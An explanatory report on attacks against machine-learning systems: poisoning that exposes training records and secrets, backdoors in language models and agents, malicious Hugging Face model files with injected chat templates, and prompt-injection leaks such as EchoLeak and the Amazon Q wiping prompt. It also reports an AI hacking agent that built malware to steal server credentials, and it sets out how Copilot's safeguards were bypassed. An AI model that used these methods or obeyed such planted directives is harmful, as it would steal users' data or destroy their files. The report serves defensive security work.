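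### Why wrong labels expose a record

Suppose a clinic trains a model to sort patients into "high risk" and "low risk", and an attacker wants to know whether Ana's record was in the training data. The attacker has a copy of the record and knows that its correct label is "low risk". The attacker wants the clinic's copy, if it was used, to affect the model's output as much as possible. Planting more correctly labelled copies would reduce that effect, because the model would then produce much the same output for the record whether or not the clinic had used its own copy.

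This is easiest to see with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new input by a vote among the k most similar ones. If k is 3, the attacker adds three versions of Ana's record to the training data: an exact copy with the correct label, "low risk", an exact copy labelled "high risk", and a very slightly altered copy also labelled "high risk". Then they ask the model to classify Ana's record. If the clinic used her record, the three closest examples are the original and the two exact copies, and "low risk" wins by two votes to one. If the clinic didn't, the altered copy is the third closest and "high risk" wins. The attacker can always tell whether the clinic used Ana's record, as long as no other patient's record is closer to it than the altered copy.

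Mislabelled copies have a similar effect on a neural network, even though it doesn't decide by vote. Training usually measures the error on an example as −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The example pushes the model's score for that label upwards with a strength of 1 − p. If p is already 99.99%, Ana's copy pushes with a strength of 0.0001 and changes little. If false copies have driven p down to 1%, her copy pushes with a strength of 0.99, nearly 10,000 times as hard. The false copies have turned an ordinary record into an outlier, the easiest kind of record to identify.

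Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a photo of a ship. Without poisoning, models trained on the photo gave the label "ship" 99.99% to 100% confidence, and models trained without it gave 99.98% to 100%. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% with the original photo and 0% to 2.4% without it. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore reveals that the original was in the training data.

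### How the membership test works

The attacker sees only one model, so they need to know what its confidence would have been with and without Ana's record. To find out, they train substitutes, called shadow models, on similar data plus the same poison. Half of the shadow models get Ana's record and half don't. The attacker converts each model's confidence into a score

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

which spreads out values close to 0% and 100%. The scores from each half roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then takes the clinic's model, calculates its score s on Ana's record, and works out

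Λ = (height at s of the curve for models with the record) / (height at s of the curve for models without it)

A large Λ suggests that the record was in the training data. The cut-off depends on how many false alarms the attacker will tolerate.

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Without poison, the curve for models that trained on the record is centred on 9 and the curve for models that didn't is centred on 8.5, both confidences above 99.9%. To keep false alarms to one in 1,000, the attacker has to set the cut-off at 11.59, which is 3.09 above the second centre. Only about 0.5% of the models that trained on the record score that high. With poison, the centres move to −2 and −5, or confidences of about 12% and 0.7%. The cut-off is now −1.91, and 46% of the models that trained on the record pass it. The poison makes the model much less confident in the right answer, but it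 also widens the gap between the curves from 0.5 to 3.

### What eight copies achieve

Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They picked 250 photos as targets and trained 128 models for each dataset, each on a random half of the 50,000 photos. They report the true-positive rate, the share of targets in the training data that the test finds. They measure it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning the test wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the photos outside the training data.

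With eight mislabelled copies of a target, or about 0.03% of the training data, the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 7% to 59%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised it from 22% to 69%. If the same rates applied to 1,000 people in the training data and 1,000 people outside it, the results would be:

| Rates from | People correctly identified | People wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no poison | 70 | 1 |
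| CIFAR-10, eight copies per person | 590 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, no poison | 220 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, with poison | 690 | 1 |

To find 500 of the 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, an attacker would wrongly identify 240 non-members without poisoning and an average of 0.5 with it.

Outsiders usually far outnumber members, which makes the false-positive rate more important. If 1,000 people took part in a drug trial and 100,000 similar people did not, a rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms. Poisoning would increase the number of people the attacker names from 170 to 690, and the share named correctly from about 41% to about 86%.

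The attacker must plant copies for every person they ask about, including the outsiders. Checking the 2,000 people in the table would take 16,000 false records. In the experiments, up to 4,000 mislabelled photos lowered the models' accuracy from 92% to 88%, so a developer is more likely to notice a mass search than an attack on one person.

Poisoning raises the risk most for people whose records would otherwise be hard to identify. For the 5% of photos that were hardest to identify, adding four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. For the easiest 5%, the rate was already 73% and hardly changed. A clinic therefore can't reassure a patient by pointing out that her record looks like everyone else's.

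The attack also still works with some shortcuts. An attacker who trained no shadow models and used a single cut-off for all photos still had a true-positive rate of 43% with 16 mislabeled copies of each photo. An attacker who had only a similar-looking photo lost less than two fifths of the true positives. But the copies need to share one wrong label. When the researchers gave each copy a different wrong label, the attack worked less well than with no poison.

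A partner in a joint project can attack all the other participants at once. In another test, one of two parties supplied half of the training data and gave all of it the same label. That party could then identify half of the other party's records with a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 24% without poisoning. Some organisations that pool data use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that hides each party's data and reveals only the finished model. It doesn't stop this attack, because the malicious party follows the protocol and gets the information from the finished model.

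### From membership to the contents of a record

Planting mislabelled copies of a record can also help an attacker infer a detail missing from it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a model on census-style records to predict income, then tried to infer a person's gender from the model and the rest of that person's record. They planted mislabelled copies of the record with each possible gender. With 16 copies, the attack's true-positive rate rose from 1% to 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without the planted copies, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the other details alone.

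They also hid six-digit numbers in the training text of a small language model. Text has no labels to falsify, so the attacker planted the passage that came before the number and followed it with zeros. This made every other continuation unlikely, so the real number stood out more. In the strongest version, the attacker also chose the passage that came before the number. With 64 planted passages, the median number of guesses needed to find the secret fell from 9,018 to 230. But this attack ranks all one million possible numbers by the model's exact probabilities, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't show.

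Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, removed that requirement and assumed much less knowledge of the target. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a language model on its emails and chat messages, one of which contains a credit card number. The attacker has already planted a few dozen short texts in the training data, perhaps by publishing a dataset online or by working at the company. Each text ends with an invented number. The model learns from these texts to memorise numbers in such places, and it later memorises the real one too. The attacker then enters text similar to the words before the card number, and the model completes it with the number.

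Most tests used a model with 2.8 billion weights and a 12-digit secret. With 50 planted sentences that had nothing to do with the secret, the model gave all 12 digits correctly about 10% of the time, compared with never when no sentences were planted. An attacker who knows that the secret will follow a short biography can do better. When the planted texts were biographies of the American statesman Alexander Hamilton, the success rate was about 40%, although the victim's biography was quite different. In the most favourable conditions it reached about 80%. Larger models leaked more, up to 6.9 billion weights, the largest size the researchers could test.

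These rates depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. The secret usually appeared twice in the fine-tuning data, and the second appearance added about 20 percentage points. The poison had to come before the secret, though thousands of training steps could separate them. Most importantly, the attacker could usually query the model as soon as it had trained on the secret. After 1,000 more steps on other text, the success rate fell to zero. A card number near the end of the fine-tuning data is therefore at much greater risk than one near the beginning.

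Two studies from 2026 extend this work. In the first, *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues planted copies of a form with wrong numbers in the secret field. They put a short calculated string before each copy, which makes ordinary training lower the model's confidence in the wrong numbers, while the victim's own data raises its confidence in the right one. With 100 of these decoys per secret, nine language models gave the real number a probability above 50% for 54% to 100% of the secrets, compared with at most 1% without decoys. The attack is sensitive to the number of decoys. In one test, 50 had little effect, and 500 worked less well than 100. The attacker also needs a substitute model of the same design as the victim's, and the researchers trained for 20 passes through the data, which encourages memorisation.

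Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tried to recover other people's questions from a model fine-tuned on examples contributed by the public. Their attacker contributes ordinary questions with answers, plus examples in which the user requests a question on some topic and the reply is one of the attacker's questions. The model then responds to similar requests with questions that other people contributed. In the best case, 50 planted examples among about 5,000 raised the share of questions recovered almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%. In the weakest case, 100 planted examples raised it only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The attacker needed about 40,000 replies from the model, but not its output probabilities. The method also recovered more than Zhang and colleagues' backdoor did in every combination of model and dataset, even though their attacker controls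 the pretrained model.

### Training code that stores the data on purpose

An attacker who writes the training code has much more power than one who contributes data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) described such an attack five years before *Truth Serum*. A company runs the attacker's training code on its private data, with no internet connection. The code can't send the data out, so it hides the data in the model, where the attacker can recover it once the company releases the model.

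With white-box access, the attacker can read the data out of the weights. A computer stores each weight as a string of binary digits, and the code can overwrite the last few with training data while hardly affecting the model's answers. Using 16 digits in each of a million weights, it could store two megabytes, enough for several long books. Other versions add a term to the training formula that hides data in the weights' plus and minus signs. The term looks like a standard technique for keeping models simple. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

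An attacker with black-box access queries the model with artificial inputs that the code has added to the training data. Their labels encode the private data, one bit at a time. Developers often add artificial examples to improve a model, so adding them looks normal. A picture of 50 by 50 pixels in 16 shades of grey takes 10,000 bits, so an attacker would retrieve it by sending 10,000 of these inputs to a model that answers "male" or "female". Song and colleagues reconstructed 17 complete faces from a model of this kind.

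Malicious code can read every record and choose what to keep, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the records in advance. The password-stealing attack by Li and colleagues works the same way. But the attacker needs the victim to run the code, whereas poisoned data can arrive through an ordinary web page or user account.

### How much poison a large model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that one simple backdoor did not get harder to plant as models grew. Language models train on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and poisoning would be harder for larger models if an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, even 0.1%. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some normal text,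 a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

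This suggests that a bigger dataset is little protection against poisoning, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model leak private records. Gibberish is a simple response to learn, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. A data thief needs the model to memorise particular text from elsewhere in the training data and repeat it on request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about complex backdoors that send data out of a system.

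Furukawa and Oprea found that a fixed number of planted examples caused leaks about equally well in fine-tuning datasets of different sizes. The attack in *Truth Serum* probably wouldn't need more poison in a larger dataset either, since the false copies mainly compete with one real record, however many others there are. But some of these attacks need separate poison for each victim. At 100 decoys per secret, stealing 10,000 card numbers would take a million decoys. The attack in *Teach LLMs to Phish* is more worrying in this respect, because the same planted texts could expose several people's secrets.

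*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more harmful backdoor. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training text of models that they then turned into agents for running commands on a computer. The poisoned text had about 240 times as many tokens as the 250 documents. The trigger makes the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's script, which could copy the user's files. When the trigger was a certain kind of folder name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

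The attack still worked some of the time when 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. So a small amount of text can plant a dangerous behaviour, but making the behaviour reliable seems to take far more.

Whether larger models are easier to poison probably depends on the behaviour. In the experiment with folder names, the success rate rose from 13.1% for a model with 600 million weights to 92.7% for one with 4 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports that a larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. However, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which planted biased opinions through public discussions, found that larger models kept less of the bias after being trained to follow instructions.

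### Filters, limits and records of origin

Deduplication, which removes repeated examples, would catch eight identical photos of Ana, but it might not remove every copy, and a single mislabelled copy still raised the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 7% to about 12%. It is even less effective against planted text, because an attacker can easily reword it. Panda and colleagues made all 100 of their poisoned texts different, and the attack still worked. Deduplication is more useful on the private data, since a card number that appears only once is harder to extract.

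Filters that look for suspicious content have trouble catching poisoned examples that resemble normal data. Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge. The best detector found 39% of the planted examples, and most of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. The judge found 4%. Training only on responses, which should stop most of Zhang and colleagues' attack, also reduced the leakage of questions in Furukawa and Oprea's tests, but poisoning still increased that leakage in most cases.

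Another approach is to limit how much any one example can influence training. Tramèr and colleagues capped the error that a single photo could contribute. With a moderate cap, planting several copies of a target weakened the attack, because Ana's real record had too little influence to counteract them. But ordinary membership inference remained effective, as did the attack by a partner who supplies half of the data. A much stricter cap nearly stopped ordinary membership inference but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

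Differential privacy also covers poisoned data, because its guarantee holds for any dataset. Al Mamun and colleagues confirm that it stopped their models from producing the secrets. They also claim to have got around it by ranking candidate numbers by how sharply the model's error rises for nearby numbers, but their results don't support such a broad claim. The real secret ranked first only when they added so little noise that ε was infinite, which guarantees no privacy. At ε = 10 and ε = 100, it scored below the average decoy. The stronger objection to differential privacy is still that the noise makes the model worse. At ε = 10, the model's error was almost seven times as high as with hardly any noise.

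Data provenance checks, which record who supplied each example, could help without changing the training. They can't distinguish a malicious label from an honest mistake, but they let a developer limit how much each contributor adds and, once some of an attacker's data is discovered, find the rest. The limit would have to be very low to stop an attacker who needs only eight records, and the attacker could also spread those over several accounts. Provenance checks add little when two hospitals pool their data, because each already knows which records came from the other.

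## Malicious model files on Hugging Face in November 2026

Some files that accompany a model's weights can run programs or change the text that the model reads. In late November 2026, two security reports described attackers who had used such files on Hugging Face to try to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency.

### What comes with the weights

A model's configuration lists settings such as the number of layers. Some models include their own loading code, which the configuration can point to. This code consists of Python files that build the network before the weights are loaded. Language models also have a chat template. The weights may be in pickle, an older format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, or in a newer format such as Safetensors or GGUF. People mostly use GGUF to run language models on their own computers, with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama.

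| Part of the download | Can it run code on the user's computer? | Can it steer replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a pickle file | Yes, as soon as the user loads it | Yes, through training |
| Weights in Safetensors or GGUF | Not by themselves | Yes, through training |
| Configuration | Only by pointing to loading code | Only indirectly |
| Loading code | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes |
| Chat template | Only if the software runs it without a sandbox, which shuts it off from the rest of the computer | Yes, every reply |

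Developers write chat templates in Jinja. Suppose Ana asks her bank's assistant about her card limit. The template puts the bank's instructions first, then Ana's message with a marker showing that it came from the user, and then a marker where the reply should begin. Templates often contain conditions, for example to list the available tools only when there are some. An attacker can write a condition that adds a sentence to the bank's instructions when Ana's message contains certain words. Ana doesn't see the added sentence in her chat window.

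This is chat template poisoning, a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's text arrives with the model and can go in the place reserved for the owner's instructions. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the method in July 2025. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. Their poisoned template acts as a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so comparing them with the original's would not reveal the backdoor.

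### Pickle files and the safer formats

Python's pickle format saves an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. Loading the file runs these steps, so a file of model weights can also start malware. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, saved models this way for a long time.

In 2024, the software security company JFrog warned of the danger in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, JFrog flagged about 100 models, 95% of them built with PyTorch. Around a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. Security researchers may have uploaded some of the models.

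A safetensors file holds a list of names, sizes and positions, followed by the model's numbers, so loading it runs no code from the file. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's default setting has also blocked the usual kind of malicious pickle. Hugging Face checks uploads with a tool called picklescan and with other companies' scanners, as it explains in *Third-party scanner*.

Attackers have found ways around these measures. In March 2026, someone uploaded a fake copy of the Qwen2 model that opened a reverse shell. The researcher halaali198 reported in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that every scanner on the site had missed it because the code was in a type of archive that PyTorch can open and the scanners can't. In July, Mascellino (2026) described in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* three flaws in other loading software that let a model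 run its own code despite a safeguard against this.

An attacker can also give the user a script to run. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that included a script to fetch data-stealing malware. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May.

### A trojan behind the weights

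On November 26, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which are folders of files with a record of every change. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files. The project read 572,184 chat templates without running them. The next day, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

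An account called Mir2k had published two of the five files, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Both contained a Windows trojan, a harmful program disguised as something useful, after the last block of model weights. GGUF allows this because the start of the file lists where each block begins and how long it is, and programs read only those blocks. If the last block ends at byte 5,000,000,000 and the file has 5,011,470,000 bytes, a program such as llama.cpp ignores the final 11.47 million bytes, which is the size of the Mir2k trojan. The Safetensors loader would reject such a file because it requires the listed blocks to fill the file exactly.

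The attacker tried to hide the program from scanners. In the first model, the attacker added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. The second model held a compressed copy, which lacked the byte patterns that identify a Windows program.

The trojan in the model files couldn't start by itself. Mir2k uploaded the models with clean chat templates on November 22 and 24, then replaced the templates on November 26. The new templates added an instruction, written in French, to begin every answer with a specific command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model and chatting with it did no harm.

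Because of the delay, anyone who inspected the template in the first few days would have found nothing wrong, and people who downloaded the models early have the trojan on their disks but not the instruction that would lead them to start it. Düzgün found no earlier public report of this combination, although *EvilModel* (2021) had already hidden malware in the last digits of a model's weights, much as Song and colleagues hid training data there.

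*Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) and *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describe what the trojan, named ollie, can do. It steals saved passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, but can't read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets the cryptocurrency wallets Phantom and MetaMask, and can record keystrokes, the clipboard, the screen and the webcam. It mines the cryptocurrency Monero for the attacker when the computer is idle. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes, and ending its process crashes Windows.

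### Instructions for coding agents

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model on November 21 and 22, aimed at people who work in security. When the user's latest message includes "What is", the template in these files adds a fake system directive to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The files themselves contain no hidden program. The attack can work only if the model obeys the directive and is driving an agent, such as a coding assistant, that has access to PowerShell and permission to run the command.

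In *BadNets* and the face recognition attacks, the attacker or an accomplice had to show the trigger to the system. With these files, the victim supplies the trigger by asking an ordinary question. Because such questions are common, the attacker gets many chances, but the behaviour is also easier to notice. Nobody has established what the script does, because Malspark could not recover it. Attackers can also hijack coding tools through the documents and web pages the tools read, without supplying the model.

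### Fake models built by an AI agent

Three days before the Malspark report, JFrog published its own findings in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes them in detail. On November 24, a new account uploaded what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model. The model's configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, so the malicious code would run on any computer whose owner had allowed the model to use its own loading code.

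The upload contained two other ways to run the same code. It included a pair of malicious pickle files, which current versions of PyTorch block, and a chat template written to break out of the program running it. Transformers, Hugging Face's main software for loading models, prevents this by running templates in a sandbox, but some servers run them in plain Jinja without one.

The code targeted credentials on company servers. It collected an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers, and the settings that a server passes to its programs, which often include passwords and API keys. It then saved this data as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that lets its servers exchange data freely with Hugging Face might not notice the upload.

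JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. According to *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool that criminals have also used to steal signing certificates. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. That mistake exposed the operation, but nobody has identified the person behind it.

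Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model that had no weights. The model contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to check, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for the storage folders and databases of what seems to be one particular system for running models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim.

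### What five in 3.27 million means

Five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. Most of those repositories hold no GGUF files, so a fairer basis is the 226,310 that do, which gives about one in 45,000. Both rates include only the malicious repositories that Malspark's scanner could recognise on one day. The scan did not cover JFrog's 13 repositories or the fake OpenAI model because Hugging Face had already disabled or removed them.

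Another scan, *Canary*, found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700, which is nearly six times Malspark's rate. *Canary* looked for any template that secretly changes a model's output, including templates that suppress content, so the two scans probably used different definitions of "malicious".

Neither result covers backdoors learned by the weights. GGUF files usually store rounded weights to save space, and *Mind the Gap* shows that a model can be trained to behave normally at full precision but misbehave after rounding. In one test, the rate of insecure code was 88.7 percentage points higher after rounding. Such a file can have a clean template and no extra bytes, as can a model whose weights an attacker has altered to capture fine-tuning data.

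The number of victims is even less certain. Düzgün describes 2,428 downloads as more than 2,400 victims in the report's headline, but notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times. Mir2k's models had the dangerous template only from November 26, so many of their 1,946 downloads up to November 27 may not have included it. Even with the template, infection occurred only if a Windows user ran the line. The number of infections is unknown and could be zero.

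Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that detects the kinds of tampering described in the report, and so has some interest in drawing attention to them. But part of the findings has independent support. Cornelißen checked a copy of a timdedid model in Ollama's public library, and its SHA-256 hash, a checksum that is practically unique to a file, matched the one in Malspark's report. That copy was still available on November 29 and had 173 downloads.

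### Hugging Face's response

All five models were still online on November 27. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaching its content policy, and the download count had reached 2,807. The company does not appear to have commented publicly on how the files got past its checks. Disabling a repository does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

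File size is one likely reason the checks failed. Hugging Face has said in *Malware Scanning* that it scans every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository, and Cisco announced a partnership to scan every public file. However, Cornelißen reports that the company's documentation now limits the scan to files under 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models has 9 billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. The timdedid models are much smaller, but an ordinary virus scanner would find little in them because the harmful part is a few sentences of text.

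Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a model, so the attackers did not need to break into the company's systems. Hugging Face had a separate break-in in July but saw no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Checking a downloaded model

No single check would have caught all of these files, but a few habits would have stopped most of the attacks:

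- Start from the original developer's website and follow its link to the model. A famous name in a repository's title proves nothing. Mir2k was a new account with 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting. All five of Malspark's finds posed as "uncensored" models, whose safety training someone has removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models of this type on the site in July. They rarely come from the original developer, so their users are used to trusting strangers.
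- Record the exact version and its SHA-256 hash, and review every update before using it. This would have kept out Mir2k's later template. The hash only shows that a file hasn't changed, and the first version already contained the trojan.
- Read the chat template in the downloaded file itself, because Pillar Security warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains another. Reviewing templates is less work than it sounds. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* counted more than 180,000 models with rounded weights on Hugging Face in January 2026, but only around 2,600 with distinct templates. A user can also replace the built-in template with one they have reviewed.
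- Refuse to run a model's own code unless someone has read it, and prefer Safetensors to pickle. Many popular models won't run without their own code, so someone will often have to read it. Servers that load models should be able to download from Hugging Face but not write to it, which would have blocked the theft in the JFrog case.
- Run unfamiliar models and agents on an isolated machine without real accounts or passwords, and never paste a command from a model's reply into PowerShell without understanding it.

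A scanner such as gguf-radar can check GGUF files for poisoned templates and extra bytes without running anything. It can also rebuild a file with the same weights but without the extra bytes. Cornelißen had not tested it and advises users to read its code before using it, since it is also a new download from a little-known source.

Anyone who finds one of the five models should stop using it, but a company may need to keep the file as evidence. If the trojan has run, Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the computer, changing passwords from a clean device and eventually reinstalling the system. The owner should also assume that the attacker has access to any cryptocurrency wallet on the computer.

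## Workplace AI assistants and coding tools used to steal data

The poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face could affect only people who downloaded a stranger's model. Many office workers use an assistant that their employer bought from a large software company and connected to their email and files, and programmers use AI coding tools that can run commands on their computers. An attacker who gains control of such an assistant or tool can use whatever access its owner has given it, without altering the model.

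### EchoLeak, an email that could make Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the security start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, an indirect prompt injection.

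When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot first searches the data the employee can open, including emails, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It then passes the question and the most relevant passages to a language model as one text. Emails from strangers are in the same mailbox as the rest, so Copilot can retrieve them too.

The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. Ravia assumes that the search works much like face matching, by turning questions and passages into embeddings and picking the passages closest to the question. An email about one subject would be close to few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many office subjects, such as leave and staff induction. The search would treat each section as a separate passage, so they repeated their instructions in each one.

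Suppose an employee's questions fall evenly across 50 subjects. Over five questions, an email about one subject has a 9.6% chance of coming up at least once, while an email that covers 20 subjects has a 92% chance.

The attacker also needs a way to get the data out. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the researchers instructed it to include an image in the answer shown to the employee and to put the most sensitive information it could find in the image's web address. A browser loads images automatically, and the server that receives the request can record the whole address, including the stolen text.

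Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way. The table draws on Ravia's account and on Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*.

| Safeguard | Purpose | How the researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Keep emails with hidden instructions away from the model | They worded the instructions as if for the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside websites from answers | They had the model write links in a less common format that the filter missed |
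| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown sites | A Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |
| References to sources | Show the employee which documents Copilot used | They told the model not to mention the email |

The researchers' first version required the employee to click a link, as did an earlier Copilot flaw that *Trust No AI* (2024) describes and that Microsoft fixed in July 2024. The next version used an image instead, but the employee had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. The final version used the Teams service, which made both steps unnecessary.

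Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background. In Ravia's more technical account, the email does nothing until the employee asks a question that makes Copilot retrieve it.

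The attack could leak anything in the model's context, meaning the text available to it at that moment. That includes the conversation, the passages Copilot has retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company. An attacker could not copy a whole mailbox at once, because the context holds only a small part of it at a time and the stolen text has to fit into a web address. A password or the price in a confidential offer would fit easily.

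### What Microsoft fixed, and whether anyone used the flaw

Aim reported the flaw privately. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. It finished the fix that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix a flaw like this, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

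Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These changes block the route the researchers found, but the model still receives trusted and untrusted text together, which Gruss calls "the basic design flaw". Aim sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from such warnings, but Gruss is right that this mixing makes prompt injection possible.

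Nobody has reported an EchoLeak attack on a real customer. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know, but outsiders can't check its logs. GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed exploitation as "none" three days after the flaw became public. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked on a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it.

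Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft counted the attack as reaching beyond the flawed component, which fits an attack in which an email can expose files stored elsewhere.

ChatGPT's Deep Research tool had the same weakness as Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the flaw, called ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August. If a user had connected the tool to Gmail, hidden text in an email could make it look up private messages and send them to an attacker's website. The request came from the service's servers, not the user's browser, so security software on an employer's computers and network might not have recorded it. There is no evidence that criminals used this flaw either.

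### The altered Amazon Q extension

EchoLeak left Copilot itself unchanged. A month after it became public, a hacker altered Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that helps programmers write code, before it reached its users. The hacker targeted the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that the extension had nearly a million installs. On July 13, 2025, the hacker added unapproved code to the extension's project on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and Amazon included it in a public release, version 1.84.0.

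The code a hacker added to Amazon's AI coding agent contained a prompt instructing the agent to wipe the user's computer, as 404 Media first reported in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The attacker didn't have to write a program to find and delete files, because the agent could already run commands and would work out how to do this itself.

The hacker got in through an ordinary permissions mistake that did not involve AI. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the incident to a GitHub access token, a code that lets one program act on another system. The extension's automated build process held the token, which had inappropriate permissions.

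According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the attack code ran whenever a user started the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the Q assistant. Users had to remove version 1.84.0 and install 1.85.0. AWS said that no customers lost data. The prompt was written to destroy data rather than steal it, but an attacker could have used the same route to send a very large number of programmers a prompt that collected passwords.

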